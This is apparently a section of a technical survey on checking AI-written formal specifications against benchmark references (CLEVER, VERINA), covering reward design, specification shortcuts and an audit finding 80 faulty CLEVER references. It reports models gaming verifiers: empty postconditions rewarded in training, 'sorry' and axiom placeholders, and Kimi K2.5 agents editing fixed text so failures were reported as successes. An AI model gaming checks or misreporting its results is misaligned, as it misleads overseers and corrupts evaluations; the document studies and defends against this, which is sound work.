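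A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r is the answer's reward. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Suppose a model writes four specifications, each rewarded 1 if the solver confirms it and 0 otherwise. Two are correct, but the solver confirms only one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the confirmed specification gets an A of 1.73 and the other three get −0.58. Training therefore discourages the correct specification that the solver missed as much as the two wrong ones.

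If none of the four answers in a group passes the check, they all get the same reward and the group provides no training signal. When 1% of answers pass, about 96% of groups of four have no passing answer. A check that misses most equivalences therefore wastes much of the training, even if it never accepts a wrong answer.

Missed equivalences only lower the score in a benchmark, but in training they also change what the model writes, because a solver is more likely to confirm a specification that resembles the reference. The reward therefore favours the reference's wording as well as its meaning. This could be harmless, or even useful if the resulting specifications are easier to verify, but it would also make the training score rise faster than the share of correct answers. StepFun-Formalizer's reward is a version of BEq restricted to `exact?`. In tests by Poiroux and colleagues, this kind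 of check found only 30.9% of the equivalent pairs. The model still improved, so a reward can be useful even if it misses many correct answers.

False acceptances are probably more dangerous in training than missed equivalences. If a check wrongly accepts one answer in a thousand, a benchmark score barely changes. In training, however, that answer can get the same 1.73 reward as a correct one, which makes the model more likely to write it again. With Re:Form's verification reward, empty postconditions spread because Dafny accepted them. Tan also found that models trained on Dafny programs exploited weak specifications. No experiment described here compares the harm from false acceptances with the harm from missed equivalences, so this ranking rests on the argument and those two cases.

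## Which shortcuts the comparison blocks and which it leaves open

A specification can pass a check without describing the task, even if the checker makes no logical mistake. Which bad specifications pass depends on whether the check is a one-way proof (the specification is at least as strong as the reference), a two-way proof (it is equivalent to the reference) or a set of tests. CLEVER and VERINA also require a proof that the program meets the reference. A wrong program fails this proof whatever shortcut the model took, but the proof can't rule out a bad specification because it doesn't involve the generated specification.

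The verdicts on the following shortcuts assume that the reference is correct and that some program can meet it.

### A postcondition that is always true

If the generated postcondition is `true`, the implication P ∧ Q̂ ⇒ Q holds only if every output is correct. Both the one-way and the two-way proof therefore fail for any task with a possible wrong output. The specification also fails tests that include a wrong output, but it passes a suite with only correct outputs because it accepts every output.

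The problem is common in practice. *ExVerus* (2026), a system that repairs proofs for the Rust verifier Verus, drew on a dataset of Verus programs translated from Dafny. Many of the tasks had preconditions and postconditions that were always true, which made the programs trivial to verify. To filter these out, the researchers asked a language model five times, with slightly different prompts, whether each specification made its program trivial, and took a majority vote, which left 67 tasks. A proof against a reference would have been more reliable, but someone would have had to write a reference for every task.

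The comparison also depends on a strong reference. Some postconditions in Tan's training tasks were so weak that programs returning a constant could meet them. If the reference were that weak, an equally weak generated specification would pass every check.

### A few easy properties

A specification can also list true properties of the answer and omit the difficult one, as the four election theorems did. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), an environment that tests how well agents turn problem descriptions into Verus specifications, includes two clear examples, both written by OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

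In one problem, the task is to group numbers into pairs with no common factor above 1. The generated postcondition requires only that the two numbers in each pair are not both even, so it accepts the pair (3, 6). In another problem, the task is to form the rectangle with the smallest P²/S from a list of available side lengths, where P is the perimeter and S the area. The generated postcondition requires a rectangle with available sides but does not require P²/S to be the smallest possible.

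Neither specification is as strong as a correct reference, so no one-way or two-way proof exists. Tests are less reliable here, because they expose a weak specification only if they include a wrong output that has the easy properties. Suppose there are two sticks each of lengths 2, 3 and 7. The best rectangle is 2 × 3, with P²/S = 100/6, or about 16.7. A test with the wrong answer 2 × 4 does not expose the weak specification, which rejects this rectangle because there are no sticks of length 4. A test with 2 × 7 does expose it, because the sticks can form this rectangle and the weak specification accepts it, although its value is about 23.1.

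### An impossible precondition

A generated specification with `requires false` covers no inputs, so P ⇒ P̂ fails for every valid input. One-way proofs, two-way proofs and any test with a valid input reject it. If the precondition excludes only some valid inputs, both kinds of proof still reject it, but a test rejects it only if it uses one of the excluded inputs.

The opposite mistake, a precondition that is too loose, does not make the program's proof easier, because the program has to handle more inputs. In one *Verus-SpecGym* problem, the input is a list of n rectangles, and the program has to find a point shared by at least n − 1 of them. The description guarantees that such a point exists, but specifications by GPT-5.3-Codex and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro left out this guarantee. According to *Verus-SpecGym*, no program could then be proved correct, because the proof depends on the guarantee.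 If no point lies in n − 1 of the rectangles, a specification that still requires one is impossible to meet.

### An impossible postcondition

A one-way proof accepts `ensures false`. It would also accept a specification of the rectangle problem that is correct except for the missing promise, as with the list specification that omitted `requires xs != []`.

Requiring a proof in both directions rules out both `ensures false` and the specification with the missing guarantee. Tests reject `ensures false` as soon as they include a correct output, but they reveal the missing guarantee only if they include an invalid input, here a list of scattered rectangles.

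This shortcut inflates only the score for writing specifications. Requiring the model to verify a program against the specification it wrote prevents the shortcut. Sosso and colleagues report that this step exposed contradictory specifications that the equivalence check had missed.

### A specification that restates the code

A model that has already written a program can write a specification requiring the result to equal whatever the program returns. Proving that the program meets this specification is then trivial, even if the program is wrong. For example, if the task is to find the largest element of a list, a program that returns the last element meets a specification requiring the last element.

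Ye and colleagues say they require the program in VERINA's end-to-end task to meet the reference because of this shortcut. Comparing the specifications also blocks it. Suppose the model's specification requires the output to equal f(x) for every input x, where f is the model's program. Only programs that behave like f meet this specification, so it is at least as strong as the reference exactly when f meets the reference. The one-way proof therefore has to show that the program is correct, which is the difficult work the model avoided in the other proof.

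A specification that requires exactly the output the program returns passes the one-way comparison if the program is correct. It passes the two-way comparison only if the reference allows a single output for each input. In the rectangle problem, several points may lie in n − 1 rectangles, so a specification that requires the particular point the program returns is too strong to pass the two-way comparison.

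Ye and colleagues also gave models the reference program while they wrote specifications. This hardly changed o4-mini's score, which was 51.0% without the program and 50.6% with it, and a manual inspection found no specifications that copied the code. This does not show that copying would be rare in training, because the prompt asked for a specification of the program's behaviour and the models had nothing to gain from an easier proof.

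Copying in the other direction, from specification to program, is harder to prevent. In some of Tan's tasks, the supplied specification included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model's program called it. The program was correct, so comparing specifications would not catch this. Only the person writing the reference specification can prevent it, for instance by avoiding definitions that can be run as programs.

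### The shortcuts compared

The table assumes that a prover finds every proof that exists. The last column shows whether a wrong program could pass verification if it only had to meet the generated specification. Requiring a proof against the reference specification rejects these programs in every row.

| Generated specification | One-way proof | Two-way proof | Tests | Can a wrong program meet it? |
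|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcondition always true | rejects | rejects | reject, with any wrong output | yes |
| A few easy properties | rejects | rejects | reject only with a wrong output that has those properties | yes |
| Impossible precondition | rejects | rejects | reject, with any valid input | yes |
| Impossible postcondition | **accepts** | rejects | reject, with any correct output | no |
| Restates a wrong program | rejects | rejects | reject only with an input that the program gets wrong | yes |
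| Restates a correct program | accepts | accepts if each input has one correct output | accept, unless a test has another correct output | no |

### When no program can meet either specification

The two-way column assumes that some program can meet the reference. Without this assumption, CLEVER's theorem has a gap. Writing P for the whole reference specification and Q for the whole generated one, the theorem is

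∀f. (∀x. P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x. Q(f, x))

If no program can meet P and no program can meet Q, both sides are false for every f. Two false statements are logically equivalent, so the theorem holds even if P and Q have different requirements.

Here are two specifications for a function on natural numbers:

```
def specA (f : Nat → Nat) (x : Nat) : Prop :=
  x > 0 ∧ f x = x

def specB (f : Nat → Nat) (x : Nat) : Prop :=
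  x > 0 ∧ f x = x + 1
```

For any positive x, `specA` accepts only the output x and `specB` accepts only x + 1. But for x = 0, both require 0 > 0, which is false. No function meets either specification on every input, so the theorem that they are equivalent is true. The author probably meant to write "if x > 0, then" instead of "x > 0 and". With that correction, each specification could be met, but not by the same function, so the theorem would be false.

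An alternative theorem compares the specifications one input at a time:

∀f. ∀x. (P(f, x) ↔ Q(f, x))

The pair above fails this version. For the function that returns its input unchanged and x = 3, `specA` holds and `specB` does not.

The two versions are equivalent if every input has an acceptable output under each specification and neither specification refers to the program's output on other inputs. The alternative theorem implies CLEVER's because specifications that agree on each input separately also agree on all inputs together. The proof in the other direction has four steps.

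1. Assume that CLEVER's theorem holds. Choose any input a and any output b that the reference accepts for a.
2. Define a function f that returns b for the input a. For every other input, let f return some output that the reference accepts. This is possible because every input has one.
3. The function f meets the reference on every input. By CLEVER's theorem, it also meets the generated specification on every input, including a. The generated specification therefore accepts b for a.
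4. Repeat the argument with the specifications exchanged. They accept the same outputs for every input, which is what the alternative theorem requires.

If the reference accepts no output for some input, step 2 fails because there is no suitable function f.

### Problems 67 and 160

Sosso and colleagues found empty proofs of this kind for two CLEVER problems. Problem 67 gives a phrase such as "5 apples and 6 oranges" and the total number of fruits in a basket, and asks how many are mangoes. The reference requires certain values to exist for every input string, but they do not exist for malformed strings, and no precondition excludes those strings. Problem 160 evaluates arithmetic expressions. Its helper function returns no result for division by zero, and nothing excludes expressions that contain it. In each case, a single bad input makes the reference impossible to meet.

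If no program can meet the reference specification, CLEVER's theorem is true exactly when no program can meet the generated specification either. The comparison therefore rejects every specification that a program can meet, including the correct one, and accepts `False`.

An agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 proved both empty equivalences in a run that asked for up to four specifications per problem, each based on a different reading of the description. These additional specifications led to accepted proofs for 11 problems, two of which were the empty ones. The agent wrote its specifications before seeing the references, so it probably did not choose impossible ones deliberately. Agents in earlier runs had also reported success on problem 160, because their specifications used the same faulty helper as the reference. They did not report the fault, which the researchers found by inspecting the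 results.

One of the two repairs Sosso and colleagues suggest is to compare the specifications input by input. This would reject `specA` and `specB`, but it would also reject valid specifications that relate outputs on different inputs, such as CLEVER's absolute value example. It would still accept an impossible specification that makes the same mistake as the reference, because the two would agree on every input, as two copies of `specA` do.

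The other repair is to require, for each specification, a program proved to meet it. One program would be enough for both, because the equivalence theorem guarantees that any program meeting one specification also meets the other. This repair keeps the more permissive form of the theorem and excludes reference specifications that no program can meet, but somebody has to write the program and prove it correct.

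CLEVER's end-to-end score already includes this safeguard, because a problem counts as solved only when a program is proved to meet the reference specification. Empty equivalences can therefore inflate only the separate specification score. That score matters most to people who use CLEVER to measure how well a model translates descriptions into formal language, or who use the theorem as a training reward.

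### What the checker must keep fixed

A valid proof is useful only if it proves the intended statement. Ma and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can pass a verifier dishonestly, by changing the statement or by asserting something it was supposed to prove. Either makes the strongest comparison worthless, so the checking program has to keep several things fixed.

- The theorem statement has to remain unchanged. With an added assumption, a model might prove the theorem only for cases in which the assumption holds, or from an assumption that is never true.
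- The reference has to remain unchanged, and so does the generated specification once the model has seen the reference.
- The helper definitions have to remain unchanged. If a reference requires the output to satisfy a helper called `isSorted`, changing the definition of `isSorted` changes what the reference means without changing its text.
- The proof must not rely on unproved claims. In Lean, a model could add an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, or leave the placeholder `sorry`. In Dafny and Verus, an `assume` statement has a similar effect, because the verifier treats the claim as true.

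Models often leave such gaps. In VERINA's experiments on repairing proofs, Ye and colleagues classified 48.5% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 28.3% of o4-mini's as "cheat code usage", mostly `sorry`, although the prompt forbade it. They interpret this as models admitting that they could not finish the proof. A checker that tested only whether Lean compiled the file would still count these attempts as successes. In training, *SpecRL* gives zero reward to any answer that contains an `assume` statement or changes the program it was supposed to specify.

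CLEVER's evaluator takes only the parts that the model was supposed to write, inserts them into a fresh Lean file with the original reference and theorems, and compiles the result. Changes elsewhere in the model's copy therefore do not affect the official score. But an agent can still waste its whole attempt on the wrong theorem and falsely report success.

In the 2026 audit, agents built on Kimi K2.5 often edited text they were supposed to leave alone, and some of these edits turned failed attempts into reported successes. Sosso and colleagues therefore had the software that ran these agents inspect each file before asking for the result. It checked that the fixed sections had not changed and that the agent had not added axioms or redeclared any of the fixed definitions. If it found a violation, it restored the original text, explained the problem to the agent and let it continue. An agent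 that still broke the rules after three corrections received a fail.

The researchers also compared the agents' reports with CLEVER's own evaluator wherever it could check the result. The two disagreed on two solutions. A faulty test had blocked one correct solution, and an agent had reported one success as a timeout. The evaluator cannot check proofs about the agents' own specifications, so the researchers recompiled each of those separately.

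The fixed text can be wrong even when agents cannot change it. On problem 160, the agents used the benchmark's helper unchanged, but their proofs were empty because the helper was wrong.

### Models that may have seen the references

A model that had memorised a public reference could copy it and pass every check described above. The score would then measure memory instead of the ability to formalise a description. CLEVER's repository has been public since February 2025, so Sosso and colleagues could not rule out that the three models in their audit had trained on the references.

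They argue that the audit's main finding, that many references are wrong, does not depend on this.

The first argument is that CLEVER contains little that would help a model cheat. It includes Lean programs for 43 problems, complete correctness proofs for four, and no equivalence proofs. This argument is reasonable for correctness proofs but weak for specifications. A model that remembers a reference specification can repeat it, and proving that a specification is equivalent to itself is trivial.

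A stronger argument is that memorisation would hide the references' errors, because a model that copied the references would reproduce their mistakes and then prove its copies equivalent to the originals. Instead, the agents usually wrote something different and explained why the reference was wrong, typically with a concrete counterexample that anyone can check without knowing how the model found it. Agents built on GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 also judged wrong nearly all the references that the Claude agent had.

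Three accepted specifications reproduced an error in the reference. Copying would explain this, but a model could also make these errors independently. For example, Problem 95 asks whether the keys in a dictionary are all lower case or all upper case. The reference wrongly accepts keys made of digits as lower case or upper case, which is an easy mistake because converting a digit to either case leaves it unchanged.

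The researchers also ran the tests on GPT-5.1, which could not have memorised the benchmark because its stated knowledge cutoff of September 2024 predates CLEVER's release. They used a small random sample of 16 problems, nine of which had faulty references according to the audit. GPT-5.1 identified seven of the nine and did not flag any of the other seven references.

The agents' scores may still be contaminated, and Sosso and colleagues acknowledge that exposure to the benchmark could have helped the agents match the references or verify programs. In the sample of 16, GPT-5.1 completed 31 of 80 proof tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 52. GPT-5.4 is newer, so the gap may come from better proving, exposure or both.

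Ye and colleagues tested VERINA for contamination in a different way, by looking for sequences of ten consecutive tokens that appeared both in its Lean reference programs and in The Stack, a collection of about 550 million code files from GitHub. They found none, which suggests that they had not taken the programs from existing public code. The test cannot show whether later models trained on VERINA, because The Stack dates from 2022, three years before the benchmark's release. It also did not cover the reference specifications, which are what a model would need to copy to pass an equivalence check.

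To keep the solutions out of public training data, Sosso and colleagues published only a cryptographic hash of each specification, program and proof that their agents wrote. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Other researchers can request the files and check them against the hashes.

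## What happens when the reference is wrong or the task is ambiguous

A comparison with a reference is reliable only if the reference is correct and the task description has a single reasonable reading. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications in CLEVER. For another 13 problems, the reference is correct, but the description also supports a specification that is not equivalent to it. On any of these problems, a model can formalise the task well and still fail the comparison.

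### How the audit worked

Sosso and colleagues tested three agents on the benchmark, each a language model that could edit files, run Lean and respond to its error messages. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Each agent had one attempt at every step of all 161 problems under each prompt it received.

When an agent tried to prove its specification equivalent to the reference, it had to finish with one of four reports:

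- **OK.** The proof is complete.
- **Fail.** The agent did not finish the proof.
- **Issue.** No proof can exist because at least one specification is wrong, meaning that it contradicts the description or the test cases.
- **Mismatch.** No proof can exist because the specifications differ, but both are valid readings of the description.

Agents had to support the last two reports with an argument or a counterexample. The researchers then had Claude work out which of the two specifications was wrong.

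The researchers used three prompts for writing specifications. The *simple* prompt contained the plain-language description and basic instructions. The *guided* prompt added the problem's examples and test cases, along with advice on edge cases, structure and Lean syntax. Claude drafted this advice from the results of its own first run, and the researchers edited it and removed anything specific to the benchmark. The *multiple-specification* prompt asked for "all and only" the admissible readings of a description, up to four per problem. Only the Claude agent received this prompt, for the 105 problems it had not matched with the guided prompt.

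Finally, the researchers merged the Claude agent's three runs into one verdict per problem. If any run found an error in the reference, they counted the reference as faulty. Otherwise, one successful proof was enough to count the problem as matched.

| Verdict | Problems |
|---|---|
| The reference specification is faulty | 80 |
| The reference relies on a faulty helper definition (problem 160) | 1 |
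| The reference is sound, and a generated specification matches it | 65 |
| The reference is sound, but every valid generated specification reads the task differently | 13 |
| The agent wrote no valid specification | 2 |

Under this rule, one mistaken diagnosis is enough to count a correct reference as faulty. But the diagnoses were mostly stable. The Claude agent found the reference at fault in at least two of its three runs for 73 of the 81 faulty problems. The other two agents, whose diagnoses did not affect the verdicts, together found the reference at fault for 77 of the 81. The best evidence is that CLEVER's authors reviewed every finding about the references, the mismatches and the benchmark's other fixed parts, and accepted all of them.

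More than 80 references could be faulty, because a reference passes the audit when an agent's specification matches it, even if both contain the same mistake. Three accepted specifications reproduced an error in the reference, and other shared mistakes may have gone unnoticed.

### Whose judgement "valid" rests on

Sosso and colleagues scored each generated specification in two ways. It is *accepted* if an agent proved it equivalent to the reference, and *valid* if the same agent found nothing wrong with it, even if it differed from the reference defensibly or because the reference was faulty.

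| Agent | Valid, simple prompt | Valid, guided prompt | Valid in any run | Accepted, simple prompt | Accepted, guided prompt | Accepted in any run | Solved end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 147 | 157 | 159 | 59 | 56 | 67 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 136 | 140 | 150 | 49 | 56 | 60 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 121 | 123 | 140 | 34 | 42 | 46 | 35 |

(The figures for Claude in any run, and its end-to-end score, include the multiple-specification run.)

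The 159 and the 67 rest on different kinds of evidence. Lean checked the 67 proofs, whereas the 159 comes from verdicts by a fresh copy of the model that wrote the specifications. The researchers inspected the Claude agent's output for evident errors and found its arguments reliable, but CLEVER did not review the generated specifications themselves. Later attempts to verify programs sometimes exposed errors in specifications that the agent had passed.

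The claim is better supported for the 80 problems with sound references. The Claude agent matched 65 of those references, and CLEVER's developers accepted that another 13 were mismatches, which implies that the agent's reading was defensible. The other 81 valid specifications are for problems with a faulty reference or helper, and their validity rests on the agent's judgement and the researchers' inspection.

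In its first run, the Claude agent could not prove 102 specifications equivalent to their references, but difficulty with proofs explains few of these failures. The agent ran out of time on 4, attributed 66 to the reference alone, reported a mismatch for 22 and found an error in its own specification for the other 10. Better instructions reduced its own errors to 2, but its mismatches rose to 31 and it matched three fewer references.

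### A model reference that accepts "false"

Problem 72 gives a list of numbers q and a weight limit w. The program should return true if the list is a palindrome, meaning that it reads the same in both directions, and its sum is at most w. Otherwise it should return false. Thakur and colleagues use this problem in the CLEVER paper to explain how to write a good reference. They advise against the obvious version, which a model could copy:

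```
result ↔ (List.Palindrome q) ∧ (List.sum q ≤ w)
```

They recommend a version with four clauses instead, all of which must hold:

1. If the result is true, the list is a palindrome.
2. If the result is true, the sum is at most w.
3. If the list is not a palindrome, the result is not true.
4. If the sum is greater than w, the result is not true.

A program that always returns false meets the reference. For example, the list [3, 2, 3] is a palindrome with sum 8, so the right answer for a limit of 9 is true. If the program returns false, the first two clauses still hold because they begin "if the result is true". The last two hold because their conclusion, "the result is not true", is true. The same reasoning works for every list and limit.

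The four clauses contain only two requirements. "If A, then B" means the same as "if not B, then not A", so the third clause repeats the first and the fourth repeats the second. Together they forbid the program from returning true when it should return false, but nothing forbids the opposite mistake. The reference lacks this clause:

```
(List.Palindrome q) ∧ (List.sum q ≤ w) → result
```

With this clause, the reference becomes equivalent to the obvious version. Without it, a model that writes the obvious version fails CLEVER's comparison, because the program that always returns false meets the reference but not the model's specification. A one-way comparison would accept the model's specification, since it is stronger than the reference.

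CLEVER's quality checks did not catch the error. A second annotator reviewed every reference, and problem 72 is one of four for which the benchmark includes a complete proof that some program meets the reference. Such a proof shows that the reference is not too strong, but it does not show whether the reference is too weak. The reference for problem 110, where the answer is "YES" or "NO", has a similar gap, so a program that always returns "YES" meets it.

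### How the references went wrong

Sosso and colleagues had Claude sort the errors in the 80 references into twelve types. Five references have errors of two types, so the counts add up to 85.

| Error | References | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "And" written for "implies", or the reverse | 15 | Problem 152, explained below |
| Missing parentheses | 12 | Problem 45, explained below |
| A requirement on inputs for which no output can meet it | 7 | If no word qualifies, the empty string must be one of the words (143) |
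| Subtraction or division that cuts off natural numbers | 4 | Negative scores count as 0 (153) |
| Reading past the end of a list or string | 4 | The code of the first letter of an empty string must be 0 (66) |
| Confusion between number types | 3 | A list must have length n even if n is negative (100) |
| An "or" that is always satisfied | 3 | The result need not be the longest string (12) |
| A "there exists" that is always satisfied | 2 | An empty list meets the specification (34) |
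| Wrong meaning | 21 | The smallest prime in the list instead of the largest (94) |
| Missing requirement | 8 | Four positive even numbers may include 0 (138) |
| Missing edge case | 4 | 0 counts as having no even digits (104) |
| Requirement too strict | 2 | The tolerance is too small for an answer with two decimals (71) |

The first eight types affect 48 references and come from the way Lean or its logical symbols work. The last four affect 34 and are mistakes about the task itself. Two references have errors of both kinds.

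**"And" for "implies".** Problem 152 gives two lists of the same length, the scores of some matches and a person's guesses, and asks how far off each guess was. The equal length is a precondition, so it belongs in front of an implication:

```
scores.length = guesses.length → (the result is right)
```

The reference joins the two parts with "and" instead:

```
scores.length = guesses.length ∧ (the result is right)
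```

If a user supplies two scores and one guess, the second version is false whatever the program returns, so no program can satisfy the reference. `specA` contained the same mistake.

The opposite mistake is to make a reference too weak. Problem 84 asks for a number's digit sum, written in binary. The output should contain only 0s and 1s and represent the right number. The reference applies the second requirement only when the first is met, so a program that always returns "x" satisfies the reference.

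**Missing parentheses.** Lean groups ∧ before →, much as arithmetic multiplies before it adds. Problem 45 asks for the area of a triangle with base a and height h. In outline, the reference treats a base of 0 separately:

```
a = 0 → area = 0 ∧
(a ≠ 0 → 2 * area / a = h)
```

The line break suggests two separate cases, but Lean reads everything after the first arrow as its conclusion:

```
a = 0 → (area = 0 ∧ (a ≠ 0 → 2 * area / a = h))
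```

For a base of 4 and a height of 5, the condition a = 0 is false, so the whole statement is true for any area, including 1,000 as well as the correct answer, 10. Parentheses around the first line would fix the statement. Lean can't detect such an error because both versions are well-formed, and a human reviewer who trusts the layout may read the statement as if the parentheses were there.

**Default values.** Problem 66 is to sum the character codes of a string's capital letters, so the right answer for the empty string is 0. The reference looks up the string's first character, and when there is none, Lean's lookup returns a default value, the letter A, whose code is 65. The reference then requires 0 to equal 65, so no program can satisfy it.

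The table's classification is approximate. Problem 72 is among the 15 references in the first row, although its fault is a missing requirement, as the audit's summary of the problem shows. The total of 80 doesn't depend on these labels.

### What a wrong reference does to the scores

The effect on the comparison depends on the kind of error.

| The reference | A correct generated specification | A correct program | A wrong program |
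|---|---|---|---|
| is too weak (problem 72) | fails the two-way comparison, passes the one-way comparison | can meet the reference | may meet the reference |
| is impossible to meet (problem 152) | fails both comparisons | cannot meet the reference | cannot meet the reference |
| describes another task (problem 94) | fails both comparisons | cannot meet the reference | meets it by solving the other task |

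Weak references inflate the score for programs, because a proof against a weak reference may establish very little. The Claude agent verified 104 programs against CLEVER's references, and 34 of these proofs used a faulty reference, as did 33 of the GPT-5.4 agent's 105. Many programs with faulty references may be correct, but the proofs don't establish that. Sosso and colleagues identified 17 problems with types of error that tend to weaken a reference. The Claude agent verified a program for 13 of these, compared with 21 of the other 64 faulty problems. They call this analysis exploratory because they inferred the direction of each error from its type.

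Comparing the reference with an independently written specification also exposed far more errors than trying to prove programs correct. In its proof attempts, the Claude agent blamed the reference for 44 of the 81 faulty problems and completed a proof for most of the others. The comparison detects disagreement well, but it can't show which specification is wrong, and CLEVER's scoring always counts a disagreement as the model's error.

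The Claude agent solved 59 problems end to end, which is 37% of the whole benchmark but 76% of the 78 problems that have a sound reference and no other defect that rules out a solution. When Sosso and colleagues let the agent verify programs against its own specifications, and counted only the specifications judged valid, it succeeded on 151 problems. The doubts about the agent's judgement of its own work also apply to that figure.

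### When both readings are defensible

A generated specification can fail the comparison even when neither it nor the reference is wrong. In Problem 30, the task is to return the positive numbers in a list. The reference accepts them in any order, so for the input [−1, 2, −4, 5, 6] it accepts both [2, 5, 6] and [6, 5, 2]. The agent's specification requires the numbers to stay in their original order, as a programmer would probably expect. It is stronger than the reference, so it passes a one-way comparison but fails a two-way one.

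The task in Problem 32 is to find a root of a polynomial of odd degree, given its coefficients. A root is a number at which the polynomial equals 0. The reference accepts any number at which the polynomial is within one millionth of 0, but the agents' specifications required exactly 0. According to Sosso and colleagues, the agents could not have guessed this threshold because neither the description nor the examples mention an approximation.

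The exact specification is a natural reading of the description, but no program with the required output type can satisfy it. Lean can't compute with arbitrary real numbers, so CLEVER requires the program to return a fraction. The only real root of x³ + 2 is the negative cube root of 2, which is not a fraction. The reference accepts −1.259921, where the polynomial's value is about 0.0000002. Requiring a verified program would expose the conflict between the exact specification and the output type, but comparing that specification with the reference only shows that they differ.

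Even with the approximate reading, no agent verified a program for problem 32. CLEVER's suggested program uses Newton's method, which improves a guess by following the slope of the curve. For x³ − 2x + 2, its guesses alternate between 0 and 1 forever. In earlier experiments, an agent replaced this method with bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval that contains a root.

Across the Claude agent's runs, the researchers recorded 142 reasons for mismatches.

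| The two readings differ about | Times recorded |
|---|---|
| which inputs count, or what happens at the edges | 73 |
| the form of the output, such as its order | 37 |
| how to split up or process the input | 22 |
| the meaning of the task | 10 |

Most disagreements concern inputs that the description hardly mentions. The task in Problem 0 is to decide whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. For a list with fewer than two numbers, the reference accepts any answer, but the agent's specification requires false. A user would rarely notice the difference, but the two-way comparison counts it as a failure like any other.

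The direction of a mismatch depends on which agent writes the specification. In the first run, 15 of the Claude agent's 22 mismatched specifications were stronger than the reference and only 1 was weaker. For the GPT-5.4 agent, 4 were stronger and 12 were weaker. A one-way comparison, which only requires the generated specification to imply the reference, would therefore accept most of Claude's mismatched specifications but few of GPT-5.4's, although both agents read the same descriptions.

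The split between 80 faulty references and 13 mismatches is also less clear than those totals suggest. All three agents reported a mismatch for only 8 of the 13 problems, and the GPT-5.4 agent judged the reference wrong in the other 5. Problem 27 asks for a string with upper and lower case swapped, but its reference checks only the case of each output character, so it accepts "aBCDE" as the answer for "Hello". The audit counts this reference among the 80, although it elsewhere describes the same reading as uncommon but defensible. Reclassifying a few such cases would not change the main result, because most of the 80 references are impossible to meet, accept absurd programs or describe a different task.

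### Why 290 attempts matched only 11 problems

If a mismatch comes from choosing a different reading of the task, a model could write specifications for several readings, one of which might match the reference. To test this, the Claude agent was given the multiple-specification prompt. It wrote 290 specifications for the 105 problems and proved 15 of them, covering 11 problems, equivalent to the references.

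The yield is this low mainly because 81 of the 105 problems have a faulty reference or helper. A correct reading of the task cannot match a faulty reference. The agent matched the reference on two of these problems, but in both cases the generated and reference specifications were equivalent only because neither can be satisfied.

It matched nine of the 24 remaining problems. It had already matched five of these with the simple prompt, so the additional readings added four matches. The other 15 are the 13 mismatches and the 2 problems without a valid specification.

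One likely reason the agent did not find the right reading for the 13 mismatches is that a description can leave several choices open at once. Problem 19 asks for a string of number words in sorted order, and the audit lists three kinds of difference for it: how to split the string into words, which inputs to cover, and how strictly to compare the words in the input and output. If each had just two options, there would be eight combinations, and the agent could submit only four. Problem 32 has no fixed number of readings, since every choice of tolerance gives a different specification.

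The extra attempts also brought back missing requirements. These had disappeared from the Claude agent's own mistakes under the guided prompt, but became its most common mistake when it had to explore different readings.

### Other checks of the references

Other researchers have tested references without writing a second specification. Feng and colleagues applied three property-based tests to the references of CLEVER and VERINA, using each benchmark's own test cases:

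1. The input must satisfy the precondition.
2. The correct output must satisfy the postcondition.
3. No other output may satisfy the postcondition for that input.

For the third test, a program tries random outputs and small changes to the correct one, such as flipping true to false or deleting an element. Their own system had drafted a specification with an error much like the one in problem 72, and this test caught it. The task was to decide whether a list is a rotated sorted list, and the draft required only that the list have this property if the result is true. For the list [1, 2, 3], the answer should be true, but the draft also accepted false.

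The tests found 18 problems in CLEVER and 13 in VERINA within a day on one laptop. The AI prover Aristotle helped raise the VERINA count to 16, made up of 12 postconditions that were too weak and 4 that were incorrect.

Fourteen of the 18 CLEVER problems are also among the audit's 80. The other four, problems 9, 29, 30 and 96, show the limits of the method. In problems 29 and 30, the reference leaves the order of the output open, and the audit classed both as mismatches. The third test allows only one correct output per input, so it flags every reference that deliberately allows several. The audit found the reference for problem 96 sound, and the fault in problem 9 is in the reference program, not the specification.

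The tests also missed 66 of the audit's 80 faulty references, including the one for problem 72, which the third test should in principle catch. This may be partly because the benchmark's test cases use valid inputs, and many references fail only on inputs they should have excluded.

In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that proves Lean programs correct. Before each proof, it runs the program on random inputs to check whether the output violates the specification. These tests found counterexamples for 10 CLEVER problems and 23 VERINA problems. CLEVER has no reference program for most problems, so Li and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write the missing ones and checked them by hand. A counterexample may therefore come from a faulty program instead of a faulty specification. This method can detect a specification that rejects correct outputs, but not one that is too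 weak, because a correct program also meets a weak specification.

Before the main audit, Sosso and colleagues asked AI provers to prove that the reference programs meet the reference specifications. They could use 49 CLEVER problems, including six examples, and all 189 VERINA tasks. The provers identified 17 faulty entries in CLEVER and 6 in VERINA. Two of the VERINA faults were in the logic of the specification, two were missing preconditions and two were bugs in the program. Claude Code proposed a correction for all 23 entries, and the best agent then proved 20 of the corrected statements.

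| Method | CLEVER | VERINA | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property-based tests of the references (Feng and colleagues) | 18 of 161 | 13 of 189 | Specifications that reject a known correct output or accept a wrong one |
| Running programs against the specification (Li and colleagues) | 10 of 161 | 23 of 189 | Specifications that reject a program's output, and faulty programs |
| Proving reference programs correct (Sosso and colleagues) | 17 of 49 | 6 of 189 | Specifications that the reference program does not meet |
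| Comparing independently written specifications (Sosso and colleagues) | 80 of 161 | not tested | Any difference in meaning |

VERINA's references seem more reliable than CLEVER's, although nobody has audited them in the same way. In the closest equivalent, Feng and colleagues compared generated specifications with 188 VERINA references and blamed the reference in 16 cases and an ambiguous description in three. If the 14 harmless differences between preconditions count as mismatches, as they would in the CLEVER audit, the total is 17 out of 188, or 9%. That is close to CLEVER's 13 out of 161, even though VERINA's unclear descriptions had been expanded.

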